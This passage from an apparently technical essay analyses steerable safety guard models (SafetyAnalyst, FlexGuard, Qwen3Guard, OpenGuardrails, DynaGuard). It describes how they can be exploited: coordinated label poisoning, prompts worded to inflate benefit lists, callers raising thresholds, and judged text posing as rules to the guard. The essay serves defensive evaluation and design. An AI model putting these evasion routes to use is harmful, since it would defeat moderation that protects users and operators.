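In the fitted system, even the strongest benefit subtracts only 0.0759, so it would take 14 such benefits to cancel one harmful effect with a contribution of 1. In the 2024 version of their paper, Li and colleagues suggest that the process that produced the WildJailbreak labels may have given too little attention to the benefits of answering. The tree sizes suggest another possible reason for the low weight. If harmful and benign prompts have similar numbers of benefits, counting benefits does little to predict the label, and fitting will tend to give them little weight. Under either explanation, 0.0759 reflects a particular dataset and is weak evidence of how much benefits ought to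 matter, so a developer has good grounds for changing it.

### Changing the weights by hand

A developer can adjust the weights from the top down, by choosing numbers that match a policy. The phishing example scores −0.05, so the system narrowly allows the prompt. (For comparison, a quarter of WildJailbreak prompts score below −1.34 and a quarter above 3.71.) Its three largest harms, all in the Deception category, contribute 0.21, 0.07 and 0.07. If the developer of a product for vulnerable people raised the Deception weight by a fifth, those three effects would add another 0.07, the score would rise to at least +0.02, and the system would block the prompt. It would also become stricter about every other prompt with Deception in its tree, including a novelist's question about con artists.

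Li and colleagues also suggest lowering the importance of benefits, or raising the weight for financial loss in a product for businesses. The published formula has no weight for financial loss. Its 16 category weights depend on the type of action, such as fraud, rather than the type of effect, such as lost money, so a developer would have to extend the formula first. The three largest benefits in the example each subtract 0.13, which is more than the fitted maximum of 0.0759. The example probably uses older weights, because the 2024 version of the paper gave benefits a relative importance of 13.4%. Anyone who builds on the example should recompute its score.

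The categories are also coarse. The game studio that permits blood but not severed limbs can't express that rule, because both fall under Violence & Extremism, which has one weight. Li and colleagues propose splitting the categories, for instance dividing Hate/Toxicity into harassment, hate speech and others. This would allow finer policies, but someone would have to choose each extra weight or supply the labels to fit it.

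Raising a harm weight or lowering a benefit weight can only raise scores, so a change made up entirely of such adjustments can't unblock anything. A provider that reviews only changes that permit something new can therefore skip reviewing these. If a customer raises the weight for Self-harm and lowers the one for Deception, some scores may rise and others fall. The provider can still find out how this would affect past traffic without running the specialists again, because the trees stay the same. It only has to store the trees and recompute the sums.

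### How reweighting changes the effect of errors

Consider an invented request with two harmful effects, which contribute 0.8 and 0.1, and six full-strength benefits, each of which subtracts b:

H = 0.8 + 0.1 − 6b

At the fitted value of b = 0.0759, the score is +0.44 and the system blocks the request. An operator who runs a medical reference service might find this too strict and raise b to 0.2. The verdict changes at b = 0.15, so the score falls to −0.30 and the request goes through.

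| Value of b | Score with six benefits | Verdict | Benefits needed for the system to allow the request |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0759 | +0.44 | Blocked | 12 |
| 0.15 | 0.00 | Allowed | 6 |
| 0.2 | −0.30 | Allowed | 5 |

The last column matters for exploitation. Suppose another request has the same harms but only three real benefits. It scores +0.67 at the fitted weight and +0.30 at b = 0.2, so the operator's policy still prohibits it. The benefit specialist would have to wrongly list nine more benefits for the system to allow this request at the fitted weight, but only two more at b = 0.2. Each of the specialist's mistakes now has a larger effect on the decision, even though the specialist is no less accurate than before and the operator had a legitimate reason for the change.

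Inventing two benefits would not be unusual, given how many effects human raters found implausible. According to the *Model Card for BenefitReporter*, the benefit specialist is instructed to list as many distinct and valid actions, stakeholders and beneficial effects as it can. That makes sense for a model meant to be thorough, but because the formula adds benefits without limit, a prompt that produces a long list gets a lower score than one that produces a short list. Whoever writes the prompt can't change the weights but does influence the list through the prompt's wording, and a higher b increases the effect of that influence on the score.

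Overlooked benefits also matter more. At b = 0.2, the system permits the original request only if the specialist identifies at least five of its six benefits. If the specialist overlooks two, the system blocks a request that the operator wanted to permit.

The published tests don't show much about how good the benefit trees need to be, because the trees have very little influence under the fitted weights. When Li and colleagues randomly shuffled the benefit values, F1 on ordinary prompts from WildGuardTest fell only from 90.9 to 89.9, and on adversarial prompts it stayed at 79.6. Shuffling the harm values lowered the two scores to 78.6 and 71.1. The system can therefore do well on this benchmark with almost worthless information about benefits. An operator who raises b to 0.2 starts to rely on the benefit trees, which those scores hardly tested.

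Capping the total that benefits can subtract, which Li and colleagues did not test, would limit the damage. With b = 0.2 and a cap of 1, the system would still allow the original request, whose harms total 0.9, but would block one with harms of 1.5 however many benefits the specialist listed. The operator could no longer permit very useful answers that carry larger risks, and someone would have to protect the cap as carefully as the weights.

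Changing the weights cannot correct for a harm the system failed to identify. Li and colleagues describe two main kinds of failure. In the first, the right answer depends on a community's standards, as with a request to explain the concept of self-harm without advocating it, and reweighting could reasonably change the verdict. In the second, the tree or the scoring is inadequate. For example, the system was asked to judge a request for a post persuading parents to give honey to babies under one, which can cause a dangerous form of food poisoning. It failed to identify the physical harm to the babies, so that harm would contribute nothing even if an operator set the Child Harm weight to its maximum.

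### What the benchmarks cover

WildGuardTest contains 960 ordinary prompts and 796 adversarial ones, which disguise the request. Li and colleagues compared SafetyAnalyst with several systems, including WildGuard, a specialised guard model from 2024, and GPT-4, a general model from 2023.

| System | F1, ordinary prompts | F1, adversarial prompts | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| SafetyAnalyst | 90.9 | 79.6 | 11.3 |
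| WildGuard | 91.7 | 85.5 | 6.2 |
| GPT-4 | 93.4 | 81.6 | 11.8 |

SafetyAnalyst scores lowest of the three on both kinds of prompt, and WildGuard's score drops much less on adversarial ones. WildGuard has some advantage because its developers trained it on a companion dataset to this test. All three systems are old by the standards of late 2026, so the table doesn't show which guard model a builder should choose today.

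The adversarial result depends partly on training. The 13,838 adversarial prompts in the training data came from WildJailbreak, whose creators rewrote plain requests using techniques that real users had tried. According to the 2024 paper, the team paired each disguised prompt with the tree for the plain request behind it, so that the specialists would learn to predict the same consequences for both. The version in that paper used 6,368 such prompts and scored 73.7 on the adversarial part of WildGuardTest, against 79.6 for the final version. The extra prompts may well have helped, but the score on ordinary prompts also rose, from 88.3 to 90.9, so other changes probably contributed.

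The WildGuardTest scores don't give a miss rate, but scores on the other benchmarks in the comparison do, because those benchmarks contain only harmful prompts. A system can't wrongly block anything there, so its precision is 1 and its recall is F1 / (2 − F1). On SORRY-Bench, a set of 9,450 harmful prompts that includes translated, encoded and persuasively worded requests, SafetyAnalyst's F1 of 75.4 corresponds to a miss rate of about 39%. WildGuard's 58.2 corresponds to 59%, and GPT-4o's 78.2 to 36%. SafetyAnalyst has the highest average F1 across the benchmarks of any specialised guard in the comparison, at 81.2, but it can still miss a large share of difficult prompts.

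On SORRY-Bench, SafetyAnalyst was the most robust of four systems to persuasive wording, such as claims that an expert endorses the request. The low weight on benefits may be part of the reason. Persuasive wording tends to make a request look useful, but each apparent benefit counts for only 0.0759. An operator who raises b may therefore lose some of this resistance.

All of these results come from one frozen set of weights. *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), a later study with the same lead author, comes closest to testing other weights. One hundred people in the United States each rated the harmfulness of 150 prompts, most of them borderline, from 0 to 100. The team refitted SafetyAnalyst's weights to each person's ratings of 100 prompts and used them to predict that person's ratings of the other 50.

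| Method | Mean absolute error |
|---|---|
| Random guessing | 0.386 |
| SafetyAnalyst, weights fitted to average ratings | 0.361 |
| SafetyAnalyst, weights fitted to each person | 0.311 |
| GPT-4.1, no examples | 0.263 |
| GPT-4.1, shown each person's ratings of 100 prompts | 0.196 |

Personal weights reduced the error by about 14% compared with weights fitted to the average, so refitting does move the scores towards the person's own values. However, GPT-4.1 did better without any information about the person. Twenty-eight weights applied to a noisy tree seem to capture only a small part of what people disagree about. The study also predicted ratings rather than verdicts and included no prompts written to fool the system, so it gives no miss rate on hostile content for any of the new weights.

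### Labels as a target

Developers can also set the weights from the bottom up by refitting them to new labels. The published weights came from a research dataset, so customers could not manipulate them. If a developer uses labels from the product's customers instead, a group of customers could try to make the system ignore a kind of harm.

A coordinated group that controls 5% of 500 labels has 25, which is more than the average of about 18 labels for each of the 28 weights. If the 250 harmful prompts are spread evenly over WildJailbreak's 13 risk categories, each category has about 19. A group that can choose which prompts it labels could therefore mark every harmful prompt in one category as harmless.

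In the simplified case of a set of identical prompts, the best-fitting score is ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is the share labelled harmful. If honest people label 18 of 20 such prompts harmful, the score is ln(0.9 / 0.1) = 2.2 and the system blocks them. If the group changes nine of those labels, p falls to 0.45 and the score to −0.2. The system then allows all 20 prompts, although the group has changed less than 2% of all the labels in the dataset.

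The effect on the real system would probably be smaller. The tree for a prompt in one category usually includes harms from other categories, which would still count. The fitting also keeps every weight at zero or above, so the group could make the system ignore a type of harm but not treat it as a benefit. Li and colleagues did not test this, so the size of the effect is unknown.

The simplest defence is to assign prompts at random. The group's 25 labels would then cover about 12 harmful prompts, or roughly one per category. In the simplified case, p would fall from 0.9 to 0.85 and the score from 2.2 to 1.7, so the verdict would not change.

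Taking the majority vote of three labellers per prompt helps further. If 5% of labellers belong to the group, it has a majority on about 0.7% of prompts, or three or four out of 500. This works less well on contested prompts, where a single vote from the group can change the result. If honest labellers are evenly split, one dishonest vote for "harmless" raises the chance of a "harmless" majority from 50% to 75%. Steerable moderation exists largely to settle such cases, so a developer can't avoid the problem by leaving them out of the sample.

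Honest disagreement can hide manipulation, and it also follows patterns. In Li and colleagues' *PluriHarms* data, people who had experienced more toxic behaviour online tended to rate prompts as more harmful, while more educated, male or liberal participants tended to give lower ratings. These traits alone explained only about 2% of the variation in ratings, so they don't justify discarding anyone's labels, but a skewed sample can still shift the weights even when everyone answers honestly. The study excluded eight of 108 participants for failing attention checks. Such checks catch carelessness but would do little against someone who reads every prompt and deliberately misrates a few.

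Some research tries to remove the incentive to misreport. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) studies how to train models on preferences from several people. It calls a method strategyproof if no labeller can get a result they prefer by misreporting, whatever the others report. A relaxed version allows a small gain of at most ε. Both definitions consider only one labeller misreporting at a time, so a method that meets them could still let a coordinated group gain. The paper also assumes that the labellers are representative of the population, which would not be true if such a group signed up in large numbers.

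Taking a median is a familiar way to reduce the incentive to misreport. Suppose 95 of 100 labellers want b to be 0.08 and five report 1 to try to raise it. The mean rises to 0.126, which cuts the number of benefits needed to allow the invented request from 12 to 8, but the median stays at 0.08. A developer could fit weights separately for each person, as Li and colleagues did in *PluriHarms*, and take the median of each weight. This needs many more labels, about 100 per person in that study. It also gives an honest minority with unusual values almost no influence, which is awkward for a method meant to serve differing values. With 28 weights, the median doesn't guarantee honesty, because labellers may care about how the weights combine.

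Experience with crowdsourced fact-checking suggests that even a clever way of combining votes needs other defences against manipulation. Community Notes, on X, relies on agreement between users whose past ratings suggest different perspectives. Using historical data from the live system, *Gaming Consensus* (2026) finds that coordinated accounts could push up to 10.7% of lower-quality notes over the threshold for consensus with fewer than ten ratings. The work led X to add a defence that the paper calls population sample filtering.

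*Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (2025) reaches a related conclusion by simulation. Even when honest raters were unpolarised and unbiased, a coordinated 20% of raters could suppress 90% of helpful notes or let through a similar share of bad ones. Polarised raters made this easier. The 20% figure is for manipulating the whole system, whereas the handful of ratings in *Gaming Consensus* is for manipulating individual notes. Manipulating SafetyAnalyst would probably be more like the second case, since an attacker might want to change only one weight.

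A developer can also limit the effect of any set of labels. Li and colleagues already restrict each weight to between 0 and 1 during fitting, and a developer could easily narrow these ranges. If the Self-harm weight must be at least 0.7 and b at most 0.15, no amount of false labelling can push either past its limit. Narrower ranges also restrict honest communities, so they should be tightest for the categories where a mistake would be most serious. Developers can use these limits against the misuse that Li and colleagues warn about in their impact statement. The same ranges can apply to weights that people set by hand.

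### Whether harms and benefits can be added up

Li and colleagues acknowledge that simply summing harms and benefits will not be enough for safe decisions. They leave open how to handle values that have no common measure, harms that are hard to quantify, and actions that may be wrong regardless of their effects.

The formula's weights ignore the type of effect, so a death and a ruined reputation count the same if they follow from the same category of action and have the same likelihood, extent and timing. Since no effect can add more than 1, five full-strength benefits at b = 0.2 are enough to cancel any single harm. For example, five groups of people each gaining some accurate information could cancel out one person's death. Adding effects across stakeholders also hides who is harmed, because many small gains for some people can outweigh a serious loss for someone else.

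A dangerous request usually produces many harmful effects, and their total can be far above 1. This explains how the system can score well on benchmarks despite the objection. But this is less reassuring for requests that threaten one person severely and offer modest benefits to many.

An alternative to adding considerations together is to rank some above others. *A Pragmatic Framework for Bayesian Utility Magnitude-Based Decisions* (2025), a general decision analysis paper, argues that when an intervention carries even a very low risk of death or a career-ending injury, its benefits may never outweigh that risk. It recommends a lexicographic rule, which checks safety first and considers benefits only if the intervention passes. SafetyAnalyst could use such a rule to block any prompt whose tree contains a sufficiently likely death, and use the sum for all other prompts.

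The words "sufficiently likely" would need careful definition. A model told to list as many effects as possible may well mention death for driving lessons or mountain climbing, so a rule that reacted to every mention would block far too many requests. A rule that required high likelihood could let through a request with a 20% chance of killing someone. Either rule would rely on the same tree as the sum, so it would also have missed the danger in the honey request. A floor that runs as a separate check on the prompt itself is more likely to catch such a case.

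## Setting a strictness threshold

A threshold sets strictness with a single number, and the deployment blocks every text whose score reaches that number. SafetyAnalyst computes its score from adjustable weights, whereas the guards in this section produce a score directly. A threshold is easy to change, but how well it works depends on how accurately the model ranks texts from mild to severe.

### Turning a verdict into a score

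Most guard models answer with a word, "safe" or "unsafe". Before choosing it, the model gives each candidate word a raw number z, called a logit, and the two logits convert into a probability:

p(unsafe) = e^z(unsafe) / (e^z(unsafe) + e^z(safe))

If the logits are 2 and 0, the probability is 0.88. A deployment with a threshold of 0.7 blocks the text, and one with a threshold of 0.9 allows it.

This probability measures how confident the model is that the text falls on the unsafe side of the line it learned in training, not how harmful the text is. Training on two labels does not teach a model to rank violations by severity. A crude insult might score 0.99 because it is an obvious violation, while a vaguely worded request for help with a poisoning might score 0.75. An operator who raises the threshold to 0.8 to permit rude language would still block the insult but allow the poisoning request.

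Many guards also give few scores between the extremes. In *Safety Reconstructed*, Lek, Mălan and colleagues (2026) showed several guards prompts a tenth at a time, and the scores often jumped from low to nearly certain when a telling phrase appeared. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) reports an extreme case, a guard that reasons before answering and puts 99.8% of its scores at zero or one. When over-blocking was limited to 1%, that guard kept only about a tenth of its recall.

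A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that it is right about 80% of the time when it is 80% confident. The usual measure, expected calibration error, groups verdicts by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy across the groups. *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) tested nine guards and found most of them overconfident. WildGuard, the best calibrated on prompts, still had an average error of 14.4%. Lek and colleagues measured a similar error, 13.8%, for the newer Qwen3Guard, although it was the best of the guards they tested at ranking unsafe texts above safe ones. Their own model's error was 8.75%.

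A common remedy, temperature scaling, divides both logits by a constant chosen on labelled examples. Dividing by 2 turns the logits 2 and 0 into 1 and 0, and the probability falls from 0.88 to 0.73. Scaling never changes how the texts rank by score, so an operator could get the same verdicts by moving the threshold. Better calibration can't make confidence a measure of severity, but it is still useful when a guard sends uncertain cases to human reviewers. In tests for *UniGuard* (2026), an uncalibrated guard would have sent them most cases.

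### Testing guards at three levels of strictness

FlexBench, a benchmark by Ding and colleagues, has 4,000 English test items drawn from public datasets. Half are prompts alone and half are prompts with responses. Its five severity tiers are benign, low, moderate, high and extreme. The strict regime permits only benign items, the moderate regime also permits low-severity items, and the loose regime permits moderate-severity items as well.

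A language model first proposed a category and tier for each item, with reasons. Five annotators checked and corrected these proposals, then reviewed a different part of the data in a second round, and a senior annotator settled any disagreements. This raised the pace from about 25 to 90 items per annotator-hour. The model and the annotators agreed on 69.9% of prompts and 63.2% of responses. Those figures don't measure how often people agreed with each other, and annotators who see a suggested label first may be inclined to accept it. The boundaries between tiers leave room for judgement.

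For guards that answer only "safe" or "unsafe", Ding and colleagues used a 400-item validation set to pick a threshold for each regime. *BingoGuard* describes a guard that also predicts a severity level, so they picked a cut-off level for that guard instead. They gave GPT-5 written instructions for each regime. The table gives F1 on prompts, with two invented guards for comparison.

| Guard | Strict | Moderate | Loose | Fall from best to worst |
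|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard | 83.0 | 75.2 | 67.1 | 19.2% |
| BingoGuard | 81.8 | 72.5 | 68.3 | 16.5% |
| GPT-5 | 71.0 | 77.6 | 71.3 | 8.5% |
| Invented: misses 15%, over-blocks 20% | 82.9 | 77.9 | 69.4 | 16.3% |
| Invented: blocks everything | 66.7 | 54.5 | 40.0 | 40.0% |

The percentages are relative, so Qwen3Guard's 19.2% is a fall of 16 points. Ding and colleagues take such falls as evidence that existing guards are brittle. (They give 15.7% for BingoGuard in their text, but the scores in their results table work out to 16.5%.)

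Qwen3Guard's fall in F1 could come mostly from the changing mix of items. The first invented guard has the same error rates in every regime, yet its F1 falls almost as far as Qwen3Guard's because violations become rarer as the regime loosens. This effect lowers F1 by only a few points when a guard over-blocks 5% of permitted texts, but by much more when it over-blocks 20%. Comparing guards within one regime avoids this problem, and publishing miss rates and over-blocking rates for each regime would show whether Qwen3Guard's own error rates change.

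Some of the tuned thresholds also look badly chosen. In the moderate regime, WildGuard scored 77.5 on responses with its ordinary verdicts but only 54.55 with a tuned threshold, exactly what a guard would score by blocking everything. Tuning should have helped the existing guards, but here it made WildGuard look much worse than it was.

### How FlexGuard learns to score severity

FlexGuard outputs a severity score from 0 to 100 instead of a confidence score. Public training data mostly has only safe and unsafe labels, so Ding and colleagues had a larger language model score each text using a rubric. The rubric has five levels, with base scores of 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90. For a response about violence, an explicit refusal belongs at the lowest level and a complete guide at the highest. The larger model then adds points for features such as major risk factors and subtracts points for mitigating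 ones.

The team compared three judge models on 1,000 items that people had labelled from scratch, and chose Doubao-1.6-Pro. Its tier matched the annotators' for 69.9% of prompts and 63.2% of responses, the same figures the paper gives for labelling FlexBench. Its scores had a rank correlation with the human tiers of 0.83 on prompts and 0.81 on responses, where 1 would mean identical order. These correlations are encouraging because a threshold depends more on the order of texts than on their exact scores.

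Some of the judge's scores contradicted the original labels. Ding and colleagues corrected these with a step they call calibration, which is unrelated to matching confidence with accuracy. It squeezes each raw score r′ into a range that fits the label:

- for a text labelled safe, r = 0.4 × r′, which lies between 0 and 40
- for a text labelled unsafe, r = 40 + 0.6 × r′, which lies between 40 and 100

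A raw score of 70 becomes 28 if the label is safe and 82 if it is unsafe. This correction raised agreement with the annotators by about two points, but it also changes scores that were already right. For example, a text in the middle of the moderate tier has a raw score of 50, which an unsafe label raises to 70. A threshold of 60 would then block the text, although the loose regime permits it. The correction also ties scores to what the original datasets counted as unsafe, which brings back some of the fixed standard that FlexGuard was meant to replace.

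Training starts from Qwen3-8B, a small open model, and has two stages. In the first, the model learns to imitate the judge's reasoning, categories and scores. The second uses GRPO, a reinforcement learning method in which the model produces several answers for each text (eight here) and learns to favour those that earn more than the group's average. The reward is:

R = c + 2 − 4 × |r̂ − r| / max(r, 100 − r)

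Here r̂ is the model's score, r is the target, and c is +1 for the right category and −1 for a wrong one. A perfect answer gets a reward of 3 and the worst possible answer gets −3. A ten-point error lowers the reward by 0.8 when the target is 50 and by 0.44 when it is 90, so training penalises errors most in the middle of the scale, where two of the three default thresholds lie.

The rubric sets those defaults at 20 for the strict regime, 40 for moderate and 60 for loose, and 40 also applies when no regime is specified. An operator with labelled examples can instead try every threshold and keep the one with the highest F1. An operator worried about exploitation would do better to set a maximum acceptable miss rate, then choose the threshold that over-blocks least within that limit. Either way, whoever supplies the labels can influence the threshold, as they can with fitted weights.

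### Results and ablations

With thresholds chosen on labelled data, FlexGuard scored 84.0, 83.1 and 78.3 on prompts in the strict, moderate and loose regimes. Its average of 81.8 was 4.5 points higher than that of the next best system, Doubao-1.8. On responses, it averaged 80.3 against 77.4 for GPT-5, a relative lead of 3.7%, although the paper's text gives 9.64%.

The default thresholds did slightly worse, with averages of 80.3 on prompts and 78.7 on responses. The largest difference was on responses in the loose regime, where choosing a threshold on labelled data raised F1 from 77.0 to 82.4. The rescaling may explain this, since it pushes some texts from the moderate tier above the default of 60. An operator who plans to use a loose setting should therefore collect some labelled examples before relying on the default.

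By the paper's measure of robustness, which is accuracy across regimes, FlexGuard has the highest worst-case score on both prompts and responses. Its scores on responses varied more than BingoGuard's, though. FlexGuard's F1 fell by 8.3% between its best and worst regimes, while BingoGuard's fell by 4.5%, but FlexGuard scored higher in all three regimes.

FlexGuard also had an advantage on this benchmark, because its training scores and FlexBench's first-draft labels came from the same rubrics. On public benchmarks with their own labels, the lead mostly disappears. FlexGuard averaged 84.0 on prompts, slightly behind BingoGuard's 84.4, and 88.3 on responses, slightly ahead of Qwen3Guard's 87.6 in its loose mode. Each of those benchmarks uses one fixed standard, so they are a weak test of steerability, but the results suggest that FlexGuard isn't much better than other guards in general.

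Ding and colleagues also trained simpler versions to find out which parts of the method matter. These are the F1 scores on FlexBench prompts:

| Training | Average | Worst regime |
|---|---|---|
| Safe and unsafe labels only | 64.3 | 59.5 |
| Random scores that fit those labels | 64.6 | 51.9 |
| Rubric scores with rescaling | 77.9 | 72.3 |
| First stage, then GRPO rewarding only the category | 69.7 | 59.6 |
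| Full method | 81.8 | 78.3 |

A continuous score helps very little on its own, as the second row shows. Most of the gain comes from the rubric, and reinforcement learning adds about four points on average if it rewards accurate scores. If it rewards only the category, the result is worse than with no reinforcement learning. The paper also tests rubric scores without rescaling, but the average it reports for prompts is lower than the score in the worst regime, which is impossible, so the benefit of rescaling on prompts is unclear.

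FlexGuard writes out its reasoning before each score. This looks useful for appeals and audits, but operators should be careful with it because the reasoning may not follow the rubric that supposedly produced the score. In the paper's own example, FlexGuard puts a response describing torture in the right category and gives it a sensible score of 94. It explains the score as 80 + 8 + 3 + 3, but the rubric has no base score of 80.

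### Thresholds and hostile content

Ding and colleagues report no separate result for adversarial content. FlexBench has a jailbreak category with 130 prompts and five responses, and some of the benchmark's items come from WildGuardTest, which contains adversarial prompts. But the published scores combine these with everything else, so we can't tell from them whether FlexGuard is easier to fool in the loose regime than in the strict one.

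Liu and colleagues tested guards on jailbreak prompts, but with models from 2024 and without varying the threshold. WildGuard reached an F1 of 92.8% but had a calibration error of 34.9%. That F1 means at most about 13% of its verdicts were wrong, so overconfidence can explain no more than about 13 points of the error. The rest must come from correct verdicts with low confidence. Since jailbreak prompts are mostly harmful, WildGuard probably caught many of them with scores just above 0.5. A deployment that raised the threshold to 0.7 could miss those prompts, and the F1 at the usual cut-off of 0.5 would not reflect those misses. Before using a looser threshold, a builder should measure the miss rate on hostile content at that threshold.

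In Ding and colleagues' tests, FlexGuard sampled its answers with some randomness, so the same text could receive different scores on different runs. A text close to the threshold might then be blocked once and allowed the next time. Turning off the randomness, or storing the first verdict for each text, would prevent this.

### Changing the setting on every request

Qwen3Guard has a much simpler control. The model labels each text safe, controversial or unsafe (*Qwen3Guard Technical Report*, 2025). Strict mode blocks controversial texts and loose mode allows them. To find controversial examples for training, the Qwen team trained two versions of a model on different mixes of safe and unsafe examples, then labeled a text controversial if the two versions classified it differently. "Controversial" therefore means that a text is near the boundary between safe and unsafe, and isn't based on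 a rating of how severe the text is.

The choice of mode greatly affects accuracy. On prompts from Aegis, a dataset with a fairly strict standard, the 8-billion-parameter model has an F1 of 91.4 in strict mode and 76.0 in loose mode. On OpenAI's more permissive moderation dataset, it has an F1 of 68.8 in strict mode and 81.3 in loose mode. The report's headline average of 90.0 uses the better mode for each dataset, so it applies only if the operator always knows which mode to choose.

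*OpenGuardrails* (Wang and Li, 2025) offers finer control by letting each request to its guard specify which categories of harm to check and how high to set the threshold. A bank could check mainly for data leaks and fraudulent advice, while a creative-writing site could turn off the check for political content. The threshold applies to the probability that the model's first word is "unsafe", which, like any confidence score, doesn't measure severity.

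Wang and Li argue that a threshold can't be set for Qwen3Guard because it answers in structured text, but Ding and colleagues set one. Wang and Li report an average F1 of 87.1 on English prompts, against 84.3 for Qwen3Guard's largest model in loose mode. This comparison uses fixed configurations, so it doesn't test what happens when a request changes the threshold or the categories. Some of their Qwen3Guard figures are also doubtful. On English prompts from RTP-LX, a multilingual dataset, they list 91.6 for the largest model in loose mode, but the Qwen team reported 74.8.

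The names of the sensitivity levels could also mislead operators. Wang and Li say that higher sensitivity should catch less certain violations, which requires a lower threshold, yet they set "low" to 0.3 and "high" to 0.7. An operator who selects "high" for stricter moderation could get the loosest of the three settings, so it is safer to set the threshold directly and test it on a few known texts.

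The two designs also differ in what an attacker could gain by changing the settings. Qwen3Guard's loose mode still blocks everything the model labels unsafe, so an attacker who switches to it unblocks only the texts labeled controversial. With OpenGuardrails, a request can switch off categories and raise the threshold to 1, which could let nearly everything through. Wang and Li acknowledge that their guard may be vulnerable to targeted attacks, but they don't discuss callers who choose a bad setting.

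Control on every request is reasonable if the caller is the operator's own server. If the request comes from software on the user's device, the user may be able to change the setting, however well the operator has chosen it. The operator's server should then look up the setting for that account and ignore any that arrives with the request. Where callers need some choice, the server can enforce limits:

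threshold used = min(threshold requested, highest threshold allowed)

categories checked = categories requested + categories that are always on

If the highest allowed threshold is 0.6, a request for 0.9 is lowered to 0.6, and a request for 0.4 is left unchanged. Callers also shouldn't see the score, because anyone probing the guard could use it to see how close a text came to passing. A caller who is allowed to vary the threshold can learn much the same from the verdicts alone, which is another reason not to give untrusted callers this control.

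### How many violations lie near the threshold

A hypothetical deployment uses FlexGuard's scale. Under a stricter regime with a threshold of 40, the true violations include 50 items that score at least 40 but below 50. Under a looser regime with a threshold of 60, they include 120 items that score at least 60 but below 70. Something then lowers every score by ten points, perhaps unfamiliar slang or deliberate disguise.

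| | Threshold 40 | Threshold 60 |
|---|---|---|
| Violations less than 10 points above the threshold | 50 | 120 |
| Extra misses after a 10-point fall in scores | 50 | 120 |

The guard makes the same error in both regimes, but the error causes more than twice as many misses in the looser one. A looser setting is not always weaker, though, because exposure depends on how many violations lie just above the threshold. A forum with many mild insults and few serious threats might have 120 violations just above 40 and only 50 just above 60, so the looser setting would miss fewer.

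However, loosening never makes any particular text more likely to be caught. The 120 items in the first deployment also violate the stricter regime, where the same error would leave them with scores between 50 and 60, still well above the threshold of 40. A looser regime can have fewer misses only because milder texts no longer count as violations. An operator who cares mainly about the most serious content should compare misses on that content alone.

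To estimate how many violations a scoring error would let through, operators can score a sample of known violations and count how many fall just above each threshold they might use. The sample should include content written to evade moderation, which may lower scores by much more than ten points. If 90 of the 120 items score at least 65, lowering the threshold from 60 to 55 would keep those 90 blocked despite a ten-point error. It would also block any permitted text that scores between 55 and 60.

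## Writing the moderation policy in plain language

A threshold makes a guard stricter or looser along a single scale, while a written policy can state almost any rule, including rules that have nothing to do with harm, such as a ban on discounts. Operators change the policy by editing a document, and anyone who can read the document can see what it forbids. Operators can calculate the effect of a change to SafetyAnalyst by recomputing its sums, but they can't do this for a written policy, because a language model has to interpret the new wording and may misread it.

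### How a guard reads a policy

A policy-following guard is a language model that receives one prompt containing the rules, the text and an instruction to judge the text against the rules. It continues the prompt with a verdict, which may be a word, a digit or a list of the rules that the text breaks. Some guards write out their reasoning first. DynaGuard, by Hoover and colleagues, can reason before the verdict or give the verdict first and explain it afterwards. Its training raises P(y | r, x), the probability of the correct label y given the set of rules r and the dialogue x.

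The structural weakness of this design is that the guard receives r and x as one sequence of tokens, distinguished only by position and a few markers. It learns in training to treat r as rules and x as evidence, but its architecture doesn't enforce this. A post can contain sentences that look like rules, definitions or exceptions, and the guard must treat them as part of the evidence every time.

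This is easier when the policy is in the system message and the judged text is kept separate, as Wallace and colleagues advise. *AdaGuard* (Feng, Ding and colleagues, 2026) also places the judged text in a delimited region that the guard model should treat as untrusted. OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard*, written for an open guard model that reads its policy at run time, recommends the same separation. However, its sample policy template ends with a slot for the content. If a developer fills in the slot and sends the whole template as the system message, the content gets the same rank as the policy and any protection the instruction hierarchy offered is lost, so it is safer to delete the slot.

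### A policy with an exception

Suppose a first-aid forum gives its guard two rules:

1. Block posts that describe an injury in graphic detail.
2. Exception to rule 1: allow the detail if the post explains how to treat the injury.

A member writes, "The cut goes down to the bone and the blood is pulsing out. Press a clean cloth on it hard, and call an ambulance." The post contains graphic detail, so rule 1 applies. It also explains the treatment, so the exception in rule 2 applies too, and the guard should allow it. If the operator deletes rule 2, the same post violates the policy and the guard should block it.

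| Post | With the exception | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Graphic detail and treatment | Allow | Block |
| Graphic detail only | Block | Block |
| Treatment only | Allow | Allow |

A steerable guard changes its verdict between the two policies only in the first row. A guard that applies a general definition of harm might allow the first post under both policies because first aid is helpful, or block it under both because the description is gory.

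The second row matters more for exploitation. While in force, the exception gives someone who wants to post gore a reason to make it resemble first aid, and a guard that reacts to a phrase about treatment without checking that the post describes any will let it through. Rule 1 alone doesn't create this opening. Exceptions should therefore depend on something the guard can find in the text, such as the treatment itself. An exception for posts "intended for education" depends on the author's word, which is no more reliable than a user's claim that a supervisor has approved the request.

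### Training a guard on thousands of policies

Guards with fixed categories perform poorly on rules like these, even when their makers say that operators can add categories. Hoover and colleagues tested this on DynaBench, their set of 543 test dialogues, each with its own policy. They gave Llama Guard 3, Meta's guard model, an extra category for content that breaks the policy, and it scored an F1 of 13.1. Feng and colleagues count 267 violations among the 543 dialogues, so a guard that blocked everything would have scored about 66. Llama Guard 3 must have missed roughly nine in ten violations. An agent offering a forbidden discount probably looks nothing like the harms in the model's training data.

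To train a guard for this task, Hoover and colleagues first wrote about 500 rules by hand. Language models expanded these to 5,000, and the team combined them into 40,000 policies, most of them short but some with dozens of rules. Other models then wrote conversations between users and agents under each policy. GPT-4o labeled the conversations by judging one rule at a time, because general models are most accurate that way. DynaGuard must judge all the rules together, which is harder. Three people checked 743 of the more difficult training examples and agreed with 92.6% of the labels. The test set took more manual work, and none of its rules appear in the training data.

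Training started from Qwen3 models and used 40,000 of these examples and 40,000 from four ordinary safety datasets. A third of the examples included written reasoning. Training then continued on 11,000 examples with GRPO, the reinforcement learning method that FlexGuard also uses.

| Model | F1 on DynaBench | Average F1 on six safety benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 13.1 | 72.1 |
| WildGuard | 20.9 | 80.0 |
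| Qwen3-8B, before DynaGuard's training | 60.7 | 68.8 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 70.1 | 76.9 |
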